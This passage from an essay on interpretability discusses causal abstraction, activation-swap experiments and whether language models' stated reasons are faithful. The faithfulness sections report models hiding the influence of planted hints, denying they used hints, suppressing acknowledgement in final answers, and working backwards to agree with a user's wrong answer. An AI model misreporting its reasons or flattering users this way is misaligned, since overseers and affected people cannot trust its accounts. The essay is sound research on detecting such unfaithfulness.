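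Other features with goal-like names may not be goals. The sparse auto-encoder for Claude 3 Sonnet had a feature that responded to sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with people. Chalmers points out that one can be sycophantic without aiming to be, or even having the concept of sycophancy. In version B, such a feature might be very active and cause the refusal, but it would still be unclear whether the model declined because it wanted to please the user or because it tends to go along with what users say.

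One way to test whether a model has a goal is to change what it believes will achieve that goal. Suppose the user had said, "I would decline this one, but I love it when people disagree with me." A model that aimed to please should now be more inclined to approve the loan, while a model that merely tends to repeat users' opinions would still decline. The test relies on a principle that Chalmers thinks is probably part of what belief and desire are, namely that an agent that wants something takes actions it believes will bring it about. A change in the agent's beliefs can therefore change its actions even when its goal stays the same.

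### What an experiment would have to show

To establish that "it declined because it believed the ratio was over the limit and aimed to keep to the limit" names two inner states, researchers would need to find both and show that they work together. The state proposed as the belief should stay the same when someone rewords the figures or puts them in a negated sentence. It should also affect decisions as a belief would. If the user writes "Suppose the ratio were 52%", the model may represent the same proposition, but it should not decline a real application because of that supposition.

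The candidate for the goal should be a different state, which researchers can change without changing what the model takes the ratio to be. They could then set the two states separately and compare the verdicts. In the table, the alternative goal is to lend to everyone who applies, and the last column describes a model with no goal that simply tends to refuse when the debt looks heavy:

| State for the ratio | State for the goal | Prediction if a belief and a goal combine | Prediction if heavy debt triggers refusal |
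|---|---|---|---|
| Over the limit | Keep to the limit | Declines | Declines |
| Within the limit | Keep to the limit | Approves | Approves |
| Over the limit | Lend to everyone | Approves | Declines |
| Within the limit | Lend to everyone | Approves | Approves |

Only the third row separates the two explanations, and an experiment that changes only the ratio does not test that row. The Othello intervention changed something like a belief while the task stayed the same. Work on function vectors concerns the task and does not show what the model believes. Neither shows a belief and a goal combining to produce an output, so at present "it believed p and aimed at q" may correctly predict what a model does without describing two states that anyone has yet found.

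## How a reason can be mapped onto a mechanism by intervention

Anyone with access to a network can read every number in it and work out how each was computed from earlier ones. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that, in a sense, we already know all the low-level causal facts about such a model. Those facts don't help anyone understand why the model declined a loan, for example. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) notes that many philosophers and cognitive scientists expected the same problem with brains. They thought we might still be far from explaining thought even if we had unlimited power to record and alter brains.

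Researchers can also start with the reason. They write it as a small causal rule, change matching parts of the rule and the network, and check whether the results agree. Causal abstraction is the theory of when such a rule counts as an accurate simplification of the network. The rule only has to state causes and effects, so researchers can test it without first deciding whether the model has beliefs and goals.

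### A rule, a network and a map

In this theory, a causal model consists of variables and mechanisms. Each variable has a range of possible values, and its mechanism sets its value from the values of other variables. Intervening on a variable means overriding its mechanism, holding the variable at a chosen value, and recalculating everything that depends on it.

A high-level causal model for the loan case might have three inputs: the applicant's payments, their income, and whether they have defaulted on a loan before. One mechanism divides payments by income to give the ratio. Another determines the verdict using the rule "decline if the ratio is above 40% or there was a past default". For the original applicant, the ratio is 52% and the verdict is to decline. Fixing the ratio at 30% changes the verdict to approval, even though the payments and income stay the same.

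The low-level causal model is the network. Its variables are activations, and its mechanisms are the calculations that its weights define.

A map connects the two by pairing each high-level variable with a group of low-level ones and specifying which values of the group count as which value of the variable. For example, it might pair the ratio with some of the activations at layer 20 on the last token of the application, and count certain patterns in them as "52%". Geiger and colleagues show that every map of this kind combines three operations: dropping the activations that correspond to nothing in the rule, treating each remaining group as a single variable, and merging values that differ only in ways irrelevant to the rule.

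The rule is an abstraction of the network if two procedures always give the same result. In one, researchers intervene on the network, let it run and translate the outcome into the terms of the rule. In the other, they translate the intervention first, apply it to the rule and let the rule run. If τ translates states of the network and ω translates interventions on it, then for every intervention i that ω covers:

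τ(outcome of the network under i) = outcome of the rule under ω(i)

This is much stricter than requiring the same verdicts. A network could match the rule's verdict on every applicant and still fail the condition, because setting the supposed "ratio" activations to the values they take in a 30% case might leave the network's verdict unchanged.

### Swapping the ratio

The usual way to test the condition is an interchange intervention, which is the same operation as the activation patching that replaced "Germany" activations with "France" ones in the earlier example, but here the rule gives a prediction for each swap. It requires two inputs, a base and a source. Suppose both are applicants with no past default. The network approves the base, whose ratio is 30%, and declines the source, whose ratio is 52%.

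1. Researchers run the network on the source and store the activations that the map pairs with the ratio.
2. They run it on the base, replace the same activations with the stored ones, and let the network finish.
3. They make the matching change to the rule by setting the ratio to 52% in the base case. The rule now gives "decline".
4. They check whether the network's output is also "decline".

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the network's output matches the rule's prediction. If researchers try 200 pairs like this one and the network declines in 184 of them, the accuracy is 184/200, or 0.92. The rule is then not strictly an abstraction of the network, because the condition allows no exceptions. Millière and Buckner note that, in practice, researchers who study large models aim for approximate abstraction.

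The strength of 0.92 as evidence depends on which pairs were tested. The network would have approved all 200 base applicants without a swap, and the rule predicted that every swap would change that decision, so swapping activations that had no effect would have scored zero. If the rule had predicted "no change" for 150 of the pairs, the same swap would have scored 0.75.

Swapping too much can also produce a high score. If researchers replaced all the activations at the final token in the last layer, the network would give the source's answer, which is "decline" in all of these pairs. So they also need pairs for which moving the ratio and moving everything have different effects. For example, the network declines a source applicant with a ratio of 30% and a past default, but moving only that ratio into the base should leave the base approved.

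The score also applies only to the kind of case researchers tested. If none of the 200 applications included a remark like "I would decline this one", we can't infer from the score what happens when a user adds one. The rule has no variable for the remark, so testing version B would require adding one.

The ratio would usually share its activations with other information, although so far I have written as if it had its own. Let R be 1 if the ratio is over the limit and 0 otherwise, let D be 1 if there was a default and 0 otherwise, and suppose that one neuron's activation is R + D and another's is R − D. These activations are 1 and 1 for an applicant with only a high ratio, and 1 and −1 for an applicant with only a default. Copying the first neuron's activation from one applicant to the other changes nothing, because it is 1 for both.

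But half the sum of the two neurons' values is R, and half their difference is D. So researchers can convert the values to a sum and a difference, replace the second applicant's sum with the first's, and convert back. The sum is now 2 and the difference is still 2, so the neurons become 2 and 0, the same as for an applicant with both a high ratio and a default.

Geiger and colleagues call a swap of this kind a distributed interchange intervention. The conversion rotates the axes along which the activations are measured, and a computer can search for the rotation that makes the rule fit best. In their example, a network is given two pairs of shapes and must classify the pairs as alike if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious rule is to check whether each pair matches and then compare the results. This rule is not visible in the trained network's weights, but the search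 can find a rotation under which the rule fits.

### "Over the limit" and "too risky"

In a later layer, the network may already have combined the ratio with the applicant's history. Researchers could then use a rule with a different intermediate variable, "too risky", which is true if the ratio is above 40% or there was a past default. The network declines if and only if the applicant is too risky.

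Swaps can show which variable a given set of activations carries:

| Base applicant | Source applicant | Prediction if the activations carry the ratio | Prediction if they carry "too risky" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, no default | 52%, no default | Declines | Declines |
| 52%, no default | 30%, no default | Approves | Approves |
| 30%, no default | 30%, default | Approves | Declines |
| 30%, default | 30%, no default | Declines | Approves |

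The 200 swaps above were all like the first row, so they could not distinguish the two. Suppose further swaps show that activations at layer 20 follow the ratio column and activations at layer 50 follow the other column. Then "it declined because the ratio was over the limit" and "it declined because the applicant was too risky" both map accurately onto the same network. The two reasons are compatible because they describe different stages of the same process, and a longer rule could include both.

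Which sentence explains the refusal better depends partly on how specific a cause should be. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo about a bird trained to peck at anything red. It is misleading to say that the bird pecked at a target because it was crimson, since the bird would have pecked at a scarlet one too. Likewise, "because the ratio was 52%" is too specific if 47% would have led to the same refusal. "Too risky" also covers people with past defaults, so it is more useful than "over the limit" for predicting refusals in general. But an applicant who wants to know what to change needs to hear about the ratio.

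The researchers also chose the name "risky". An accurate map matches patterns of cause and effect, but the support for a variable's name depends on which effects they have tested. In this rule, the variable affects only the verdict, so "about to decline" would fit every swap just as well. To justify "risky", they would need to find another effect that risk should have. For example, they could ask the network what interest rate would be fair and see whether moving the same activations raises its answer.

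### How Llama keeps track of who believes what

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta with 80 layers. They gave it short stories in which, for example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. They asked the model what one of the characters believes a container holds. If the question is about the cup, the right answer is "coffee" for Carla and "unknown" for Bob. The model got 95.2% of such questions right, and 92.3% when the story also said who could see whom. Each swap experiment used 80 pairs of stories whose questions the model had answered correctly.

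In terms of reasons, the AI model answered "coffee" because Carla had filled the cup with coffee. The researchers' high-level model gives a less familiar explanation. It labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind in the story, and stores each drink with the labels of its character and container. When asked about Carla's cup, it looks up the labels for "Carla" and "cup", finds the drink stored with them, and retrieves that drink's label, "second drink". It then uses this label to fetch the word "coffee".

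Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a *lookback*. The network makes two copies of a label. One stays beside the information, like an address, and the other goes to where the information will be needed. When the two match, an attention component brings the information forward. This arrangement makes sense for a system that reads the story before the question.

The most revealing experiment used a second story in which Carla comes first and fills a cup with tea, and Bob comes second and fills a bottle with water. The question was about Carla's cup both times, so the answer was "coffee" for the original story and "tea" for the second. The researchers copied the activations at the final token from the second story into the original. If those activations held the word "tea", the answer should have become "tea". If they held only the label "first drink", the answer should have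 become "beer", the first drink in the original story.

Both happened, at different depths. Swaps between layers 34 and 52 consistently changed the answer to "beer", and swaps after layer 56 changed it to "tea" in all 80 cases. So the network apparently identifies the drink by its position, then retrieves the word between layers 52 and 56. I find "beer" convincing evidence because it was not the right answer to either story, so transferring the second story's answer could not have produced it.

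The researchers traced earlier steps in the same way. In layers 20 to 34, the labels for characters and containers were at the character and container tokens. By layers 33 to 38, each drink's token held its own label and those of the character and container that go with it. In an earlier preprint of the study, Prakash and colleagues located that information in a 14-dimensional subspace of the model's activations, which have 8,192 dimensions at each token.

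When a story says that one character can see the other, the model seems to use an additional lookback. Replacing only the activations for the sentence about visibility changed the answer at layers 10 to 23. Replacing only those for the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. In the layers between, changing the answer required replacing both sets. This is expected if two copies of a label have to match, because changing only one leaves a mismatch. The researchers could not determine exactly what this lookback retrieves.

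The same mechanism appeared in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a smaller model from another developer. Preliminary evidence suggests that Llama-3-70B-Instruct also uses it when reading stories from BigToM, an existing set of questions about beliefs. However, the swap experiments used only questions that the models answered correctly, so they provide little evidence about errors.

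The loan case allows a test like the one that produced "beer". A base applicant pays 600 a month out of an income of 2,000, a ratio of 30%, and a source applicant pays 2,080 out of 8,000, a ratio of 26%. The network approves both. If researchers move only the payments from the source to the base, the ratio becomes 2,080 out of 2,000, or 104%, and the rule predicts a refusal. If the network then refuses, it is very probably comparing payments with income, not merely reacting to a large debt.

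### Maps that can fit anything

All these tests depend on the map, and a sufficiently flexible map can make almost any rule fit. Philosophers faced a version of this problem long before language models existed. Hilary Putnam and others had suggested that a physical system carries out a computation if its states can be mapped onto the computation's states so that the transitions match. "Triviality arguments" then convinced many people that this condition was too easy to satisfy, because with enough freedom in choosing the map, even a rock might count as running a program. Chalmers replied that the system's parts must also cause one another's states in the pattern that the computation requires. Geiger, Harding and Icard develop this reply, using causal abstraction to define what matching that pattern involves.

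*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that a causal requirement is still not enough. Most researchers use linear maps, such as rotations, but if any reversible map is allowed, any network can be mapped perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. Two of these assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.

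A rough example shows why those assumptions matter. If the activations differ for every applicant, a flexible enough map can identify the applicant from them and compute the ratio itself. To carry out a swap, researchers change the ratio in the map's output and convert the result back into activations. The map can produce activations that lead to whichever verdict the rule predicts. The rule then fits perfectly, but only because the map performs the calculation that researchers were looking for in the network.

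Sutter and colleagues also tested this on untrained networks. One task was to complete sentences like "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to", where the answer is "Anna". With non-linear maps, they reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on language models with random weights. They could also align the algorithm with the smallest Pythia models, which had been trained but could not do the task. A score of 0.92 therefore means very little unless we know how flexible the map was.

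Requiring linear maps avoids the result, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they don't always. The dilemma in the paper's title is that researchers who allow only linear maps may miss information the network uses, while those who allow nonlinear maps have no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept in exchange for accuracy.

A less drastic problem is that more than one reasonable algorithm may fit. Sutter and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues (2025), who show that many algorithms can be aligned with the same network. Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example that resembles the task with the two pairs of shapes. In one description, a circuit checks the first pair, checks the second pair, and compares the two results. In another, the same circuit checks the first pair, computes the final answer directly from all four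 inputs, and copies that answer to the output.

Each description can be calculated from the other without losing information. The first includes a step that checks whether the second pair matches. The second has no such step, but we can still tell whether that pair matches by checking whether the result for the first pair agrees with the final answer. To choose between the descriptions, we need to decide which interventions count as simple. Setting "the second pair matches" to true is a simple change in the first description, but in the second it means rewiring the circuit so that the final answer copies the result for the first pair.

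This matters more for claims about procedures than for claims about considerations. Two algorithms that describe a network's behaviour equally well must predict the same verdict when someone changes the applicant's debt, but they may differ on whether the network computes a ratio along the way, or where. Finding several good algorithms therefore undermines the claim that the reason is one particular internal state, because another algorithm may contain no such state. The explanation "it declined because the ratio was over the limit" is unaffected if the evidence for it comes from changing the application and rerunning the network.

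### What an accurate map establishes

Researchers can make an accurate map much more informative by limiting it in advance. They could decide that it must be linear and use only a few dimensions, find it using one set of applications, and test it on others with different wording. They could also look for a map of the same kind in an untrained copy of the network. If that map also scores about 0.9, the 0.92 is no evidence that the trained network contains the ratio. Sutter and colleagues found that as training progressed, simpler maps were enough to reach perfect accuracy. So a map's simplicity does seem to be evidence about the network, even if nobody knows exactly how simple a map must be. Geiger, Harding and Icard similarly argue that these issues are best explored through generalisation and prediction.

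With such limits, an accurate map establishes more than a correlation like the one between a falling barometer and a storm, because changing the activations changes the verdict as the rule predicts. The natural conclusion is that something in the network realises the rule by filling the causal role it describes. Geiger and colleagues describe the theory as a way to say when the mechanisms of one causal model are "realized by" those of another.

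But this rule uses the ratio for only one purpose, and the thought that a ratio is over the limit should also affect the model's answer when someone asks how far the payments would have to fall. Swaps can test this too. For a base applicant who earns 4,000 and has a ratio of 30%, the payments need not fall at all. After a swap that raises the ratio to 52%, the model should answer that they must fall by 480 a month. If it does, the same activations fill more of the thought's role.

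The evidence for type identity is weaker. Prakash and colleagues found that in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the label for the right drink and its counterpart in the BigToM stories played the same role, but the subspaces carrying them differed significantly. Since even one model can fill the same role in two ways, "having picked out the right item" is probably not a single kind of internal state, unless we define the kind by its role rather than its location in the network. Interchange interventions can't settle whether an individual episode is identical with its own computation, because the swaps would have the same results if the computation only realised the episode.

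Interventions can help distinguish realisation from succession. In the belief-tracking study, "Carla filled the cup with coffee" is a good reason for the answer, and it remains true. Yet someone who knew only that reason could not have predicted that a swap at layer 40 would produce "beer". To predict this, they would need the concept of a label for the order in which drinks appear, which no ordinary explanation of the answer mentions. The label adds detail to the reason without correcting it, so it supports realisation.

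Mismatches could also lead to a better concept. Of the 200 loan swaps, 16 failed. If those failures have nothing in common, the map may simply be imprecise. But suppose that in 14 of them, the source application gave a yearly income, and the network compared the monthly payments with that larger figure. A better rule would then replace "debt-to-income ratio" with something like "payments relative to whatever income figure appears in the text". If the new rule correctly predicted those 14 cases as well as the 184 that the old rule got right, its accuracy would be 198/200, or 0.99. The new variable would be a modest successor to the ratio, since it would explain why the ratio worked for most applicants and where it failed.

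## Whether the reasons a model states are the ones that moved it

A model can misstate its reasons. This matters to anyone trying to map a reason onto a network, because the obvious place to get that reason is the model's own explanation. In version B of the loan case, the model cites the ratio, but the user's remark produced the refusal, so swapping the activations that carry the ratio would not change the verdict. Researchers have spent several years measuring how often real models misstate their reasons, and their figures range from hardly ever to nearly always, partly because they do not all count the same thing.

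### Faithful, plausible and complete

An explanation can match what produced the output, and so be faithful, without being plausible or complete. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader. Completeness is how much of what mattered it includes. The loan case shows how these come apart:

| Version | Stated reason | Plausible | True | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The ratio is over the limit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
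| B | The ratio is over the limit | Yes | No | No |
| C | The ratio is over the limit | Yes | Yes, as one reason | No |
| B | The user said they would decline | Less so | Yes | Yes |

Someone who reads only the conversation can fill in only the plausibility column. The last row also shows that a true explanation may be the less convincing one, since a lender would not think much of a refusal based on the user's say-so.

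Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They count an explanation as faithful if it is a correct causal abstraction of the computation, with four conditions. Each step must matter, so that negating it would change the answer; the conclusion must depend on the steps; the explanation must disclose every critical cause; and it must be sound, meaning that it follows proper standards of reasoning. They call the four jointly necessary but also say soundness isn't strictly required, because a model can reason badly. The second claim seems right. If a model declined because it misread the limit as 4%, an explanation that cited the misreading would be faithful.

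The requirement to disclose every critical cause matters more here. It makes the explanation in version C unfaithful, even though the ratio was one of the reasons. To find out whether stated reasons are true, we have to treat completeness as a separate question.

### Planting a hint

Most of the evidence comes from one kind of experiment:

1. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
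2. They ask again with a hint that points to a different option, for example a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. They count how many of the explanations in those cases acknowledge the hint.

Comparing the two answers is the same test as rerunning the loan case without the user's remark. It gives the researchers independent evidence of a cause, and they can then check whether that cause appears in the model's explanation.

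Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023. In one of their tests, they reordered the options so that the correct one was always in the same position. Barez and colleagues recount that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked whichever option was in that position, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36% across a set of tasks when the bias pointed to wrong answers. The models' explanations contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers and no mention of the order.

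Chen and colleagues (2025) used six kinds of hint to test reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the experiment to 12 reasoning models with public weights and between 7 billion and 685 billion parameters. He ran 41,832 trials using 498 questions, 300 from a broad set of exam subjects and 198 from graduate-level science. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. The five kinds of hint that added text to the question changed the model's answer 10,276 times, about a third of the trials that included them. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that 69.7% of the explanations in those cases acknowledged the hint. The rate was 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size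 predicted very little of the difference.

DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and it scored 74.8% in Young's, 36 points higher than in Chen's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier study, and that his judge counted a broader range of statements as acknowledgement. Whatever the explanation, a gap this large means that neither score can be treated as a property of DeepSeek-R1 alone.

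Young also scored the same explanations by another method. It first searched for telling phrases, such as a mention of what the professor believes, and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three AI judges. The two methods disagreed most about the hint that most resembles the user's remark in the loan case:

| Hint | Cases | Acknowledged, per Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, per phrase search and panel |
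|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The phrase search counted any explanation that mentioned the professor in the right words, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the explanation relied on the hint to reach its answer. The 43-point gap probably arose because the models often mentioned the professor but then presented the answer as following from something else. In the loan case, a model might write, "You say you would decline. Looking at the figures on their own, I agree." This would pass a phrase search because it mentions the remark, but in version B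 it would be false.

Some explanations deny something that influenced the model's answer, which is worse than omitting it and is unfaithful by any definition. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites earlier work in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hints in a question while using one to answer it.

Young searched for key phrases separately in the models' chains of thought and in their final answers. On average, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. The figures are not enough to show this, because a final answer is usually short and leaves out most of what came before it. But a loan applicant normally sees only the final answer, so the low figure is the one that matters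 to them.

The experiment can mistake a random switch for an effect of the hint. A model may be so undecided that any extra sentence would change its answer. If it then moved at random to one of the three other options, it would land on the hinted one a third of the time, and the researchers would count the hint as the cause. This probably accounts for few of the 10,276 cases, since switches were so common, but a control with an irrelevant sentence in place of the hint would settle it.

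### Leaving out a cause

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, accept the usual results but dispute their interpretation. In their own experiments on three small models, when a model switched its answer after being given a hint, at least 80% of the explanations did not mention the hint. They argue that a network's computation is spread over many components, so any account of it in a few sentences has to be selective. An explanation that omits the hint may therefore be incomplete without misreporting what it does include.

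The loan case shows how much this matters. A hint experiment makes only one edit, which is to remove the remark. At a ratio of 52%, removing it turns a refusal into an approval in version B, and also in the form of version C where the ratio and the remark were both needed. The stated reason is false in B and true in C, and the experiment counts both as failures. To tell them apart, someone has to make another edit, by leaving the remark in and cutting the payments to 30% of income. The model still declines in version B, but approves in version C. (If either cause was enough on its own, the model declines with or without the remark, so step 3 discards the case and nobody scores the explanation at all.)

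Zaman and Srivastava's first argument that omissions often reflect incompleteness rests on repeated sampling. They generated 128 explanations for each question and estimated the chance that at least one in a batch of k mentions the hint. If n of the samples switched to the hinted answer and c of those mention the hint, the chance is:

1 − (number of ways to choose k from n − c) / (number of ways to choose k from n)

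For the professor hint, one of the models, Google's gemma-3-4b-it, scored close to 0.9 with batches of 16, but a model could get that score while omitting the hint seven times out of eight. If all 128 samples switched and only 16 mentioned the hint, the formula would give 0.90 for a batch of 16.

The authors anticipate the objection that they are selecting lucky runs. They reply that luck would raise the curves for all hints similarly, whereas larger batches barely helped for two less obvious hints (metadata, and black squares marking the right option). This isn't convincing, because a curve also stays flat if the rate of mentions is close to zero. Another problem is that the AI judge that decided whether an explanation mentioned the hint had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, so most of the mentions it reported were false and it missed most of the real ones. The authors say their results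 from two other faithfulness tests held up on a stricter set of explanations that contained no hint words.

Their analysis of causes is stronger. They split a hint's effect into a part that goes directly to the answer and a part that goes through the written reasoning. In the loan case, call the model's reasoning without the remark "old" and its reasoning with the remark "new", and let p be the probability of a refusal:

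direct effect = p(remark, old reasoning) − p(no remark, old reasoning)

indirect effect = p(no remark, new reasoning) − p(no remark, old reasoning)

If p were 0.20 with no remark and the old reasoning, 0.45 with the remark and the old reasoning, and 0.60 with no remark and the new reasoning, the direct effect would be 0.25 (0.45 − 0.20) and the indirect effect 0.40 (0.60 − 0.20). Using only explanations that did not mention the hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect above zero for the professor hint in all three small models, so the written reasoning carried some of the hint's influence.

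Even so, a hint can affect a model's decision through its written reasoning while that reasoning misstates the reason. Suppose the remark leads the model to write that the ratio is too high, and this sentence makes a refusal more likely. If the model would have written the same sentence about an applicant with a ratio of 30%, then the remark affects the decision through the sentence, and the applicant's actual ratio plays no part.

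Lindsey and colleagues traced a case very like this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The user asked the model to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, though in radians it is about 0.755. Inside the network, the model had worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing the 4 by the 5 from the next step to get 0.8. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, the model moved away from 0.8. When they changed the answer in the hint, the written working changed to fit. In a similar problem that needed only the square root of 64, the model wrote 8 whatever the user suggested.

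Here the written step affected the answer, so the explanation would get some credit in an analysis of indirect effects. But it was still wrong about where 0.8 came from. The researchers stress that the example is artificial and that they knew what they were looking for. Their method also could not show why the model attended to the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava's central claim survives these doubts. They argue that an explanation's failure to mention the hint does not prove it unfaithful, and the two versions of the loan case support this. They do not claim that models' explanations are faithful. A rate of 25% or 70% measures how often models report a cause that researchers planted, not how often the causes they did report were real.

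### Altering the written reasoning

Researchers can also test an explanation by editing it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them, then let the model answer. If the answer stayed the same, the model was not relying on the part that was removed or changed. Reliance on the written reasoning varied widely between tasks. It was highest on AQuA and LogiQA, two sets of problems that involve logical reasoning, perhaps because the models could not do those problems well without it. How much the models relied on the reasoning was not closely related to how much it improved their accuracy.

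The test is good at detecting reasoning that comes after the decision, which the researchers call post-hoc. As Lanham and colleagues put it, there is no strong reason to expect such reasoning to be faithful. But it can be. In version A, the model might settle on a refusal as soon as it has processed the figures, and only then write that the ratio is over the limit. Cutting that sentence or putting a mistake in it would change nothing, and the sentence would still be true. An explanation that follows the word "Declined" always comes too late to affect the verdict, so this kind of test cannot show whether it is faithful. (Where the reasoning comes first, it may serve as working memory, and then its wording affects the computation directly.)

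Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, asked whether a reader can tell from the text which steps mattered. They collected 1,800 solutions to mathematics problems from each of several small Qwen3 models. From each step, they had the model continue 50 times and recorded how often it reached its original answer. They measured a step's importance by how much that share changed from before the step to after it. In one solution, the model wrote twice, in nearly the same words, that it might have made an error. The first remark had no effect, but the second led the model to a wrong sign in a point's position and raised the chance of reaching its original answer from about 52% to 94%.

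Steps that clearly changed the outcome were rare, at 1.8% of all steps for the smallest model. The researchers then asked other AI models to identify these steps from the text, and scored the models' rankings on a scale where 1 is perfect. Measurement noise limited the realistic maximum to roughly 0.5 to 0.6. Models trained for this task scored 0.28 to 0.30 on solutions with wrong answers, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on solutions with right ones. Untrained judges did much worse. So even a careful, practiced reader can't tell much about what moved a model from reading its reasoning. Barez and colleagues estimate that about a fifth of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought rely on the text to show what moved the model.

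Du and colleagues also ran their own hint experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, using 100 accounts of real disputes in which most people thought the author was in the wrong. The model said that the author was not in the wrong 37% of the time without a hint and 95% of the time with a hint to that effect. The share of responses with at least one important step fell from 58% to 15% when the hint was added. In the example they show, the hint had almost entirely determined the answer before the model wrote anything, and the reasoning that followed added nothing.

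A reason can be unimportant in this sense and still be true. Du and colleagues point out that if a model is good enough to reach the right answer from any starting point, no single step raises its chances, even a logically necessary one. In version A, the model might work out the ratio however its reasoning began. The sentence about the ratio would then score zero, even though the ratio determined the outcome. This is because the measure detects where an outcome became settled, and an applicant's debt can settle it before the model writes its first word.

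### People who misreport their reasons

People can also be wrong about why they chose something. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. Most favoured the pairs towards the right, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked about it. In experiments on choice blindness, which Johansson, Hall and colleagues began to report in 2005, people chose which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. The experimenter then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had picked it. Most did not notice the switch, and some cited details that only the rejected face had.

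Nisbett and Wilson thought that people often explain their choices by applying common ideas about what influences such choices, so an outsider would give the same explanation. A language model has even more opportunity to do this, because it learns from explanations that people wrote. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) notes that such explanations may omit steps, misdescribe the writer's reasoning or be written mainly to persuade.

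These experiments support the view that people are often wrong about why they acted, but few philosophers take them to show that people never act for reasons. The shopper who liked the stockings on the right was also at the stall because she wanted stockings, and the results give no reason to doubt that.

### How the model added 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku made a different sort of error when it said it had added 36 and 59 by the school method. No hint was involved and its answer, 95, was right, but Lindsey and colleagues found that it had used two other paths. On the rough path, a feature for adding something near 57 led to a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and then to one for a sum near 92. On the exact path, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 led to one for a sum ending in 5. The only number that ends in 5 and is within five of 92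 is 95. The researchers found the same features when they traced the answer again in the conversation where they asked the model about its method.

As a report of what happened, the reply is partly right. The network had memorised the addition table for single digits, as people do, and it did combine the 6 with the 9. But the reply is wrong about the carrying. In the school method, the tens digit is 9 because the last digits add up to more than ten, whereas the traced network got the tens digit from an estimate of the whole sum.

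Barez and colleagues judge the explanation less harshly. They treat this as a latent shortcut, a kind of failure in which they consider the explanation "lossy, not false". But the reply left out the estimate and also described a step that did not appear in the tracing.

Failing to find a carrying step doesn't show that there wasn't one, because the tracing uses a substitute network that captures only part of the computation. An intervention could give better evidence, and Lindsey and colleagues carried out one that comes close. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 also helps the model predict the year in a journal citation, where volume 36 of a journal founded around 1959 has to date from 1995. When they replaced it with the feature for adding a 9 and a 9, the prediction became 1998. This shows that the feature determines the last digit, but it doesn't show whether the model carries, because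 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both carry a 1.

A better test would insert the feature for adding a 1 and a 2, which produces no carry. The last digit should then be 3 either way. If the network carries, the tens digit should drop to 8 without the carried 1, giving 83. If it combines a last digit with an estimate near 92, it should give 93.

Other models do not seem to add by the school method either. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models. They concluded that the models represent numbers along a helix, shaped like a coiled spring, and add by manipulating these helices much like turning the hands of a clock.

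#### A justification of the answer

The reply may be a justification of the answer rather than an account of how the model computed it. A teacher who asks a pupil "How did you get that?" often wants working that proves the answer right, and 6 + 9 = 15 with a carried 1 does prove it. On this reading, the model's reply is correct regardless of what happened inside the network.

This reading is easy to test when the answer is wrong, because a wrong answer has a history but no correct justification. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a small transformer that Quirke and Barez trained to add five-digit numbers. The transformer failed on sums like 77,778 + 22,222, where a 1 has to be carried through every column. It could not explain itself in words, but a chatbot that made the same mistake might describe the school method when asked how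 it got its answer. Done correctly, that method gives 100,000, which contradicts the answer the chatbot was supposed to explain. If the chatbot then apologised and changed its answer, its explanation would have been a justification, because a history would have included the mistake.

The justification reading is reasonable for arithmetic, where people usually want only a proof. It is less adequate for the loan case. "The ratio is over the limit" justifies the refusal in all three versions, and a lender who has to defend the decision may need nothing more. But an applicant who asks why the model declined may want to know what would have changed the result. In version B, the justification would lead that applicant to pay down debts that had no effect on the decision.

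#### A description at a coarser grain
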